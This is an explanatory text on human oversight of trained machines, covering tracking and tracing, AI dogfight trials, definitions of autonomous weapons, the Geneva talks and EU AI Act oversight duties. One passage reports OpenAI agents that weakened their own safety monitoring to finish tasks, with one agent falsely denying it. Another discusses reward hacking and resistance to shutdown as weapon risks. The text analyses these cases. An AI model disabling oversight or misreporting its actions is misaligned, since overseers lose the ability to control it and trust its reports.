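### Tracking and tracing

If a person can make the final decision and still not be in control, oversight needs a better test than whether the person has a button to press. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one with two conditions, called tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

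Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a hospital keeps its fire door shut to hold back smoke. A cart trained to copy the porters goes through the door once in 100 trips for no reason, and a cart rewarded for speed goes through whenever that is quickest. Neither cart responds to the hospital's reason for keeping the door shut, so both fail the tracking requirement, although they learned in different ways.

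Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. The hospital would fail this condition if its engineers understood the reward but had moved to other jobs, its managers knew only the delivery times and its porters knew only where the stop button was. Training the porters might help the hospital meet the condition, but training the cart better would not.

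Like Matthias, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who connect responsibility with control. Matthias asks whether anyone could have predicted and prevented the particular act, so he counts a machine that surprises its makers as out of control. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, control depends on whether the machine and the people around it respond to the right reasons, so a cart that finds an unexpected but harmless way round a flood could still be under control.

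Their theory is harder to apply than a scale of ten levels. A nurse with an urgent sample and a fire officer have different reasons, and tracking alone doesn't determine which should prevail. There is also no agreed measure of how reliably a machine has to respond. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that the approach could address all four gaps they describe, but they only sketch how.

### A standard of normal conduct

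Despite these objections, training does affect oversight in one way. An overseer has to notice that something is wrong before stopping the machine, and demonstrations, unlike a reward, provide a record of normal conduct.

If the hospital's cart has copied the porters accurately, about one trip in 100 should go through the fire door. Five or more such trips in a batch of 100 would happen by chance only about once in 290 batches. A porter who saw five could reasonably suspect a fault, without understanding anything about networks.

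The same alarm would be useless for a cart that learned from delivery times with a moderate penalty for leaving the porters' policy. In the earlier example with β = 1, that cart used the fire door on 11% of trips, so it would set off the alarm in about 99 batches out of 100 while doing what it was trained to do. The hospital can still compare the cart with the porters' record, but a departure from the record is no longer a sign of malfunction, because the cart earns its reward by departing from it.

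The hospital could instead compare the cart's behaviour in use with its behaviour in testing. If the cart used the fire door on 11% of trips in testing and 25% in use, the increase would be a warning. This comparison would reveal a change, but not a fault that was present from the start.

Demonstrations are also an imperfect standard, because they make the porters' lapse look normal and don't cover floods, new wards or anything else the porters didn't meet. For conduct that matters, a written rule is a better standard than demonstrations or rewards. If the rule is "Never use the fire door", a porter can recognise a violation on the cart's first trip, however the cart learned.

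### Attacks that pilots may not practise

In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which computer programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The contest led into a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which aimed to "increase trust in combat autonomy" (quoted in DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Eight teams took part in the trials, and the winner was an agent that a small company, Heron Systems, had trained by reinforcement learning.

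The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) describes how the agent fought. It flew straight at its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed head-on, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training are not normally allowed to face each other head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. The limit prevents accidents, but it is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, five fights to none. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the head-on attacks, but never fired a shot.

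The scoring helps explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, whose agent came second, give the formula. An aircraft inflicted damage while its opponent was within a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a rate of

(3000 − d) / 2500 per second

where d is the distance in feet, from 500 to 3,000. The rate is 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet, so getting closer was worth a good deal. The reward that came with the simulation counted only damage to the opponent. Nothing in it discouraged flying head-on at another aircraft.

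Pope and colleagues added rewards of their own and used different ones to train the several policies in their agent. With advice from fighter pilots, they trained one policy to get behind the opponent's tail, where the opponent can do little in response. They trained two others with rewards that ignored the direction of attack, and these learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. They used the same algorithm for all three. Designers can therefore put a human standard of conduct into a reward, but they have to think of it and write it down, whereas recordings of pilots who followed the training rules would already have contained it.

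The result is weaker evidence about real combat than the score suggests. The Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event warned that Heron's agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in a real fight (Aviation Today, 2020). The result is more useful as a lesson about oversight. Pilots had written down the training rules long before anyone trained the agent, so any instructor watching would have known at once that it was breaking them.

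### From the simulator to the cockpit

DARPA and the US Air Force next put such agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate other planes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents had taught themselves to dogfight in "billions" of simulations and had not studied pilots' reports of real engagements. Their training was therefore much like that of Heron's agent. Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, was one of the companies involved.

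In September 2023, an AI-controlled X-62A fought mock battles against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft flew nose to nose at 1,200 miles per hour but came no closer than 2,000 feet. Colonel James Valpiani, the head of the test pilot school, said there had been "no violations of the training rules", as quoted by The Debrief.

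The agents flew under several safeguards. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes software "safety trips" that limited how the aircraft could fly and helped it avoid other planes and the ground. According to Shield AI (2025), the conditions for breaking off a fight included dropping below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, though Kohler says they never had to during the dogfights. Engineers also reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the test campaign, changing over 100,000 lines of code across 21 flights.

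At these speeds, a pilot with a switch was not enough. If the two aircraft were approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, they would have closed a gap of 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. The agent that Pope and colleagues built for the earlier contest issued 50 commands a second, so nobody could have approved each one. At that pace, people have to set limits in advance and keep the power to end the whole manoeuvre.

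The evidence is limited because the statement about the rules comes from the people who ran the tests. The dogfight results are also classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the limits reduced the agents' fighting ability. Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, also said the simulations had covered rules of engagement, so the agents may have kept to the rules because they learned to, because the software restricted them, or both.

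Valpiani described a harder problem that also applies to supervised learning. The War Zone quotes him as saying that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning agents for systems that a flight depends on. Inspectors can read the written rules that a conventional autopilot follows, but they have to rely mainly on tests to check a trained network, whatever the training method.

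D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that in April 2026, AI agents flying the experimental X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a converted standard F-16. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can change between human and AI control with a switch, so this is a case of a human on the loop.

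DARPA wants pilots to eventually command teams of uncrewed aircraft. That would change oversight far more than any change in training method, because one person would direct several aircraft from a distance, with nobody on board to take over.

### Instructions that leave room

People have to tell a machine what to do before they can oversee its work. An instruction to an AI agent is usually an open delegation, which leaves the agent to choose at least some of the means. Falcone and Castelfranchi observed that the person and the agent can disagree about how much the instruction leaves open.

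In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The cases therefore can't show whether any particular kind of training was at fault, but they do show that an agent can treat oversight as something it may change to finish a task. A cart would make the same mistake if a nurse told it not to let anything hold it up and it switched off the porter's camera because porters sometimes stop it.

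Nine days later, OpenAI published a revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI based the new version on faithfulness to human intent. It wants models to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and to use judgement where the instructions are incomplete, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, OpenAI accepts that most requests are open and describes how an agent should fill them in.

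A model that followed this approach well would not have disabled the monitoring, since no sensible reading of a routine request includes that. The approach still makes an overseer's job harder in one respect. If a nurse orders the cart to use the corridor, anyone can compare the trip with the order. But if the nurse asks for whatever would be best for the patient and the cart goes through the lobby, a porter watching the camera feed can't tell whether that was good judgement or a mistake without knowing what was in the tray.

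OpenAI's cases suggest deciding what an agent is able to do separately from what it is told to do. A hospital can give its cart vague orders at much less risk if the cart cannot turn off the camera or disconnect the stop button.

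## How do weapons policy and AI law treat machines that choose their own means?

Governments have to define autonomous machines before they can restrict them. Definitions of autonomous weapons have used two different tests. The British Ministry of Defence based its definition on how much a machine could understand and plan for itself. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) based theirs on whether a weapon picks its own targets.

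### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

In its 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft, the British Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without depending on human oversight. A commander could give such a machine an open delegation, stating a result and leaving the machine to work out how to achieve it. The definition concerned the machine's abilities, so a system could count as autonomous even if people were overseeing it.

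In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his submission to a House of Lords inquiry, Enemark contrasts this with the much broader American definition. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The ICRC, which adopted a similar definition in 2021, stresses that the weapon itself triggers the strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

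An order to attack has several parts, including the target, the route and the method. The British definition covered only machines that could work out most of these for themselves. Under the US definition, a weapon is autonomous if it chooses its own target, even if engineers have fixed everything else.

When the doctrine came out, the campaign group Article 36 criticised the British definition as "narrow and futuristic" in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, since the ministry itself accepted that such machines did not exist and might never exist. Britain's promise not to develop them therefore ruled out very little. The group was more worried about weapons whose software repeatedly chooses targets, even though nobody would claim that it "understands" its operator's intent. This is a good objection, because a machine that doesn't understand what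 its commander wants is, if anything, more dangerous when it chooses targets than one that does.

In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the same inquiry in April 2023, Watts adds that the definition set Britain apart from its allies in international talks. He also describes several weapons that armed forces already use, three of which the table compares under the two tests.

| Weapon | What it does | Does it understand higher-level intent? | Does it select and engage targets by itself? |
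| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx, a naval gun, in automatic mode | Detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles | No | Yes |
| Harpy, a flying munition | Searches an area for enemy radar and crashes into the source of the signal | No | Yes |
| Switchblade 300, a munition that fits in a backpack | Recognises and tracks objects, but strikes only if its operator approves | No | No |

The Royal Navy uses Phalanx, a gun that the doctrine classed as "automated" but that is autonomous under the American definition. The ministry could therefore say truthfully, by its own definition, that it did not operate any lethal autonomous weapons.

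It made some sense to treat Phalanx differently from a machine that makes plans, because navies have used automatic defences for decades and a ban on everything the US definition covers would prohibit them. But governments can exempt missile defences explicitly in the rule. The British definition exempted nearly everything, including weapons that search for targets over land.

The ministry conceded in 2017 that other states defined these weapons differently, and by the time Watts wrote, it had withdrawn the doctrine without replacing the definition. The House of Lords committee found in 2023 that the government had no working definition and urged it to adopt one. For talks at the United Nations, Britain and other countries agreed in September 2026 on a description based on selecting and engaging targets.

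### A weapon that learned only from labels

Suppose a drone carries a camera and a network trained to recognise vehicles from photographs labelled "tank", "lorry" or "bus". Engineers write the rest of the software by hand. The drone flies back and forth over a set area and dives onto anything the network classifies as a tank with a probability of at least 90%.

For this drone, people chose every label, every flight pattern and the threshold for attack. It learned nothing from rewards and makes no plans. It still meets the US definition because it selects and engages targets without an operator after launch, but it would not have met the British one.

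The weapon's single choice, what to target, matters a great deal. Suppose there are 10 tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, and the network recognises 95% of the tanks but mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks. On average it will target 9.5 tanks and 9.9 civilian vehicles, so slightly more than half of its targets will be civilian. Few people would say that labelling all the training photographs was enough to make such a weapon closely directed.

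If an operator had to approve each strike, as with the Switchblade 300, the drone would no longer count as autonomous under the directive, even with the same network. Enemark writes that a weapon with AI is usually not an autonomous weapon, because people still perform some of its functions. A weapon that homes in on radar signals using rules that engineers wrote can also be autonomous without any machine learning.

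The definition depends on what the operator has to do, so outsiders find it hard to apply. Watts helped to compile catalogues of air defences and munitions from public sources, and found that he usually could not tell whether a weapon was autonomous, because outsiders could not verify who authorised a strike. Whether a weapon is autonomous may even change during a mission. Enemark warns that human control is less meaningful if an operator can hand over the choice of targets simply by flicking a switch.

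### Commanding by intent

The phrase "higher-level intent" recalls how many armies command people. In mission command, which the Prussian army developed in the nineteenth century, a superior states the purpose of an operation and subordinates choose the means. A superior might order a captain to take a bridge so that the division can cross the river. If the enemy has blown up the bridge, a good captain looks for a ford instead. Commanders accept the risk that subordinates will surprise them because subordinates can see things they can't, and because the enemy may cut off communications.

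These reasons apply to machines too. A drone that needs permission for every strike cannot attack once the enemy jams its radio. Some decisions also have to be made too quickly for people. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final round of expert talks on these weapons, records Singapore's example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. The United States argued in the same talks that autonomy could help carry out commanders' intent and reduce harm to civilians. Enemark reports that supporters also argue that machines would not commit atrocities out of fear or anger.

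But mission command relies on what superiors and subordinates have in common. The US Army's doctrine lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among its principles. A captain ordered to clear a village knows that this doesn't mean killing the villagers, although the order may not say so. Officers acquire this understanding by training together for years and by growing up among other people. A machine that performs well in exercises may have learned something else that happened to work there, as the agent in CoinRun did when it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin.

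Commanders can also check a subordinate's understanding by asking them to explain the plan before it starts. A language model could do this too, but the reasoning that models write down often omits what they relied on, so the commander would learn less from it.

Enemark describes other differences. A network may detect a rifle without judging who is carrying it or why. The laws of war also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no common unit for comparing a life with a military objective. Soldiers sometimes disobey an order for a greater good, or spare an enemy the rules allow them to kill, but a machine built to follow rules would not show that kind of mercy. A court also can't punish a drone as it could a captain, which is one source of the responsibility gap.

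Better machines could weaken some of these objections, since a future system might interpret a scene more accurately than a frightened young soldier does. But better performance would not make a machine punishable. It also would not remove the danger Enemark mentions, that machines could speed up attack and defence so much that a conflict escalates before people understand what is happening.

The case for letting machines fire is strongest when commanders can specify almost everything that matters in advance, as when a ship in open sea is shooting down missiles. The machine then doesn't need to understand anybody's intent, because its orders leave only the target open. Even then, Watts reports that some air defence operators have lost track of the situation, and of how the system was choosing its targets, as their job changed from controlling it to supervising it.

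### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement, after three years of work on successive drafts.

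The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that this leaves unclear what counts as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the parts be "operating together". In a network where one sensor spots a target, another confirms it and a launcher somewhere else fires, the parts may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to determine in advance what the weapon consists of. Many states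 have a legal duty to review new weapons before they use them.

The longest arguments were about control. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the experts' working draft at the start of 2026, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* shows that the chair had already asked in 2025 whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before the weapon selected its target. In the last week of talks, the chair suggested reordering the phrase to "control and human judgement".

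Delegates thought that the change affected what the rule would require. Israel supported it because some people might read "human judgement and control" as requiring continuous human control while the weapon is operating. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement by designing a system, setting its limits and deciding to activate it. Britain argued that human control is only one kind of control a weapon may need, and that human judgement is the critical part. Singapore objected to another proposal, that people should be able to put their judgement into effect throughout the operation, because constant control seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" to apply to both judgement and control.

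A hospital faces a similar choice in how to control its cart. It can lock the fire door or give a porter a stop button. The lock may be more reliable, but only the porter can respond to something nobody foresaw, such as a patient lying on the floor.

The ICRC took a position between the two sides. It told the United Nations meeting that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. On this view, a commander may let a weapon operate without direct control if its effects are predictable enough and the commander has limited where, when and against what it can operate. The ICRC regarded the measures in the draft as a minimum that every user must meet, while Canada thought they should vary with the context.

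According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft of July 2026 prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft also required testing in realistic and varied conditions, and adequate predictability and reliability in how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Other measures under discussion would have ensured that only a human could change a weapon's targets and that people could deactivate it.

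The ICRC was dissatisfied that the July draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target when a commander launches a weapon, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements adopted in September kept a requirement of control and human judgement, with measures for putting it into practice. They also require that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Austria complained that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control set no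 new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia wanted each state to decide what form control should take. States therefore still disagree a good deal about what the agreed wording requires.

On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference agreed only to continue the talks for two more years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a rulebook. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Human Rights Watch had argued in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September text was already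 a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding law.

### Objectives in civil law

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so a drone and a hospital cart can come under different rules even if they contain the same network. The act takes most of its definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under both definitions, an AI system infers, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions from its input.

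The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system referred to objectives that humans had defined. The OECD dropped this condition in 2023, so the definition now covers systems whose objectives nobody wrote down. Its memorandum on the change gives the example of a language model that acquires implicit objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

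The European Commission explained the EU definition in 2025 guidelines that do not bind the courts. It describes explicit objectives as goals that a developer encodes directly, such as a cost to minimise or a total reward to maximise. Implicit objectives are goals that people can deduce from a system's behaviour or from the assumptions behind it. These goals may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings.

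Under the Commission's guidelines, both supervised learning and reinforcement learning can give a machine explicit and implicit objectives. A cart that learns by copying porters has the explicit objective of minimising the logarithmic loss, and its implicit objective might be to reach the laboratory. A cart that trains on delivery times has the explicit objective of saving minutes, and may have learned an implicit one, such as going to a particular room in the basement. The Commission also distinguishes both kinds of objective from a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind.

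The guidelines treat all the main kinds of machine learning as techniques for building AI systems. A spam filter is one example of supervised learning, and a robot arm that learns to grasp objects is an example of reinforcement learning. Untrained systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded can also qualify as AI systems.

The Commission's guidelines exclude some traditional programs from the definition of an AI system, including a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a formula that people wrote. The guidelines count an email filter as an AI system, even though the chess program chooses its own means to a result much more freely. The freedom to choose means therefore does not determine whether a machine is an AI system under the guidelines.

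### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit and border control, and AI that is a safety component of certain products. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, decide not to follow it, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use. A stricter rule applies to some systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other features. In most cases, at least two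 competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone may act on it.

If Article 14 applied to the hospital's cart, a stop button would meet only part of the duty. The porter would also need to know that the cart tends to go through the fire door when it is running late, and have the time and authority to stop it. The provider could still let the cart choose its own route, as long as somebody could oversee the result.

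Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as lifts.

### Where the training method matters

Neither these definitions nor Article 14 depends on whether a machine learned from examples or from a reward. A research paper for the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), groups the criteria for effective human control of weapons under five headings, none of which is training: understanding the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervening, and responsibility.

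Training can still affect how hard it is to comply. A weapon that learned by trial and error may use a tactic that nobody anticipated, which would make it harder to meet a rule that its effects be predictable. A weapon that uses a classifier can also fail that rule if it encounters vehicles unlike any in its training photographs. The army would have to test either weapon.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to cover training in their technical documents. Where relevant, they must describe how people labelled the data, for example for supervised learning, and what the system is designed to optimise. An inspector could therefore learn what the examples contained and what the score rewarded, which is more useful than knowing only which method the provider used.

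The act also has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Providers must guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. They can describe planned changes during the system's first assessment. If a later change goes beyond that plan and affects whether the system complies with the act, the provider needs a new assessment. These rules apply whether the system learns from examples or from a reward.

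## Why do descriptions of real systems blur the distinction?

The technical documents that the EU's AI Act requires should let an inspector see what examples a machine was trained on and what its score rewarded. Nearly everyone else has to rely on product names, release notes, news reports and introductory courses. These often use one word for two things, so a reader can mistake a fact about training for a fact about human control.

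### Supervised by labels or by a driver

In machine learning, "supervised" means that the training examples came with the right outputs, not that someone has to watch the finished machine. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, a 2026 post by the chipmaker NVIDIA about its driving model, uses the word this way when it offers developers recipes for "supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning".

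Carmakers also use "supervised" to mean that a person watches the car. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes "supervised E2E driving" as a new kind of product, in which the car drives while somebody behind the wheel monitors it and takes over if necessary. E2E, or end-to-end, means that one network turns raw sensor data into steering and acceleration. Companies commonly train such networks by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so the product's name doesn't indicate how the network was trained.

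Both meanings of "supervised" apply to a Tesla update of 20 October 2026 for the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. Tesla's notes, reproduced in Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics*, say the company "distilled" a driving model built for its newer computers into a version for older ones, passing on improvements that include "Reinforcement Learning (RL)". In distillation, one model's outputs typically serve as the labels for another. The older cars' software therefore probably learned from labels produced by a model that had learned partly from rewards. "Supervised" in the product's name refers to the driver, who has to watch the software, but it also partly describes this probable training method.

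Sometimes the driver supervising a car also supplies its training labels. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla used drivers' interventions as a training signal for an earlier version of its driving system. A driver who brakes for a cyclist is overseeing the car, and if Tesla later trains on the recording, the braking also becomes an example of the right action, much like a demonstrator's correction in DAgger. The braking protects the cyclist immediately, but training on it can help only after the system is updated.

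### People in different loops

The term "human in the loop" is similarly ambiguous. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) gives "the use of human workers to label data" as a simple form of human-in-the-loop machine learning, but also uses the term for an operator who overrides a drone that has mistaken a civilian for a combatant. The people who labelled the drone's training images may have finished years before the flight, and they cannot intervene during it.

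Some people in Rahwan's examples do a little of both. Someone who marks an email as spam deals with that email and helps train the filter. He also counts the programmers of a driverless car, working over several years, as humans in a very slow loop, because they can be held accountable for the harm it does. By that standard, almost every machine has a human in the loop, since somebody built it. A hospital that buys a cart advertised as having "a human in the loop" should find out whether that person can stop the cart.

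### One part of a drone

Descriptions of military drones often cover several components without distinguishing them. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for British politicians from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, warns that "terminology in this area is inconsistent". It describes the Ghost, a mini helicopter then on trial in Britain, as able to "fly autonomously and identify and track targets using algorithms for image analysis".

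That description covers at least two jobs. The software that analyses images probably learned from labelled pictures, the usual method. The software that flies the aircraft could follow rules that engineers wrote, or a policy trained by reward in a simulator. The briefing gives no training method for either. A reader who knows about the image recogniser might assume that people also showed the drone how to fly, and a reader who focuses on "autonomously" might assume that the drone decides what to attack.

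The same briefing describes two armed British systems, and the division of work is clearer for these.

| System | What it can do by itself | What people decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghost, a surveillance drone | Fly, and identify and track targets | Not specified |
| Reaper, an armed drone | Fly | Whether to fire |
| Dual Mode Brimstone, a missile | Search an area, then identify, track and strike vehicles | Which area to search, before launch |

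"Autonomous" describes the Reaper's flight but not its weapons. The Brimstone has more freedom to choose a target, although it may contain nothing that learned. Accounts of the X-62A can also mislead if they mention the "billions" of simulations in which its agents taught themselves to dogfight but leave out the safety limits engineers placed on them.

Critics of these weapons also treat what is true of one part as true of the whole. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, divide machine learning into supervised learning, reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels, and conclude that all three rely on "some sort of pattern or classification". This is misleading for reinforcement learning, since a policy that steers an aircraft produces actions and need not classify any targets. Colijn and Podar then list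 reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and resistance to being shut down as risks of autonomous weapons in general.

In one of their scenarios, a weapon assigned to reduce the sound of gunfire attacks building sites and firework displays. Its classifier may be mistaking fireworks for gunfire, in which case better training recordings might solve the problem. Alternatively, the weapon's score may count every loud noise. Somebody would then have to change the score, because even a perfect classifier would not help. Calling both faults "reward hacking" would lead engineers to change the score when the classifier is at fault.

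Some of the risks Colijn and Podar describe, such as a loss of accuracy when soldiers change their uniforms, do apply to a plain classifier. Resistance to shutdown is much less plausible in a drone that only flies a fixed pattern and dives at whatever its camera labels a tank. That drone makes no plans, so it cannot work out that a stop button could prevent it from completing its attack.

### Goals and guidance

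Every learning algorithm minimises or maximises something, so people can describe any trained machine as having a goal. In *What is reinforcement learning?*, an introduction on IBM's website, updated in March 2026, Murel and Kavlakoglu (2024) write that the learner's "only objective is to maximize its cumulative rewards". They also describe supervised learning in terms of maximising the accuracy of predictions.

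"Goal" can also mean what a user asks for. A Tesla driver enters a destination, and the car would have a goal in this sense even if it had learned to drive entirely by copying people. A claim that a machine "pursues a goal" could therefore refer to the quantity that training improved, the result that the trained machine tends to bring about, or a user's instruction. CoinRun showed that the first two can differ greatly.

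Murel and Kavlakoglu also write that reinforcement learning takes place "in the absence of any guidance from a human user". This is true in the narrow sense that nobody has to show the learner the right action. But they then list possible rewards for a self-driving car, including shorter journeys, fewer collisions, staying in lane and avoiding sudden braking. People have to choose and weigh these rewards and decide where the car practises.

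Their own example makes this work easy to overlook. They say a car might save time by driving on the pavement, but that doing so may reduce its value function. Since a value function only forecasts rewards, that would be true only if people had penalised driving on the pavement or something likely to follow from it, such as a collision.

Other introductions blur training and use. Microsoft's undated course page *Discover Autonomous Intelligence technologies* states that machine learning models "learn from data over time as they operate". Some do, but most stop learning before anyone uses them. An overseer who believed this description might wait for a machine to learn from a mistake it will keep repeating until engineers retrain it.

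### Copying and reward in Waymo's research

Driverless cars show how hard it can be to name a training method even when researchers describe it fully. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study by researchers at Waymo, Google and Berkeley, trained a simulated car on over 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. They chose the policy, π, to maximise

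E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[ln π(a | s)]

The first part is the expected discounted reward. The second is the negative of the logarithmic loss on the expert's actions, so increasing it means copying the expert more closely. λ sets how much copying counts.

The reward, R, consisted of two penalties. The first began when the car came within a metre of another vehicle and grew as the gap closed, so the penalty was 0.6 points at a gap of 0.4 metres. The second began a metre inside the edge of the road, rose to 1 point at the edge and reached its maximum of 2 points a metre beyond it.

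Neither penalty covered traffic lights, comfort or even reaching the destination, so the car had to learn all of these by imitation. The reward specified only what to avoid, while the examples showed both the purpose of the trip and how to drive. This differs from the usual account, in which reward supplies the result and examples supply the means.

The table shows how four policies performed after training on the hardest tenth of the recordings. A failure is a ten-second segment in which the car hit something or left the road, and progress is the distance the car covered compared with the expert.

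| Training | Failures on the hardest 1% | Failures on all driving | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method. Across all driving, it had slightly more failures, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The policy trained on reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and made poor progress, which is unsurprising because it was not rewarded for progress. Adding a small reward for progress to the combined method helped the car get further without making it much less safe.

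The simulation was also unrealistic because other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and attributed 15 to this. In those cases, the car was no longer where the expert had been, and another vehicle ran into it.

This training is hard to sum up in one term. "Reinforcement learning" fits, because the algorithm made eight updates from the reward for every one from the examples. "Imitation" also fits, because the car learned its road manners from the experts. People had also labelled about 86,000 segments to train a separate classifier that picked out the difficult recordings, so supervised learning helped decide what the car practised.

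### How Waymo describes its taxis

Waymo has published less detail about the software in its taxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains its driving model, the Waymo Driver, by reinforcement learning in simulation. Another model, the Critic, evaluates the driving and also searches records of real trips for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives to that poor driving for the Driver to learn from.

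The company used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving, but it now has far more driverless miles than recorded human ones. The examples its software copies no longer have to come from people, since they can include the software's own trips and improved versions of those trips.

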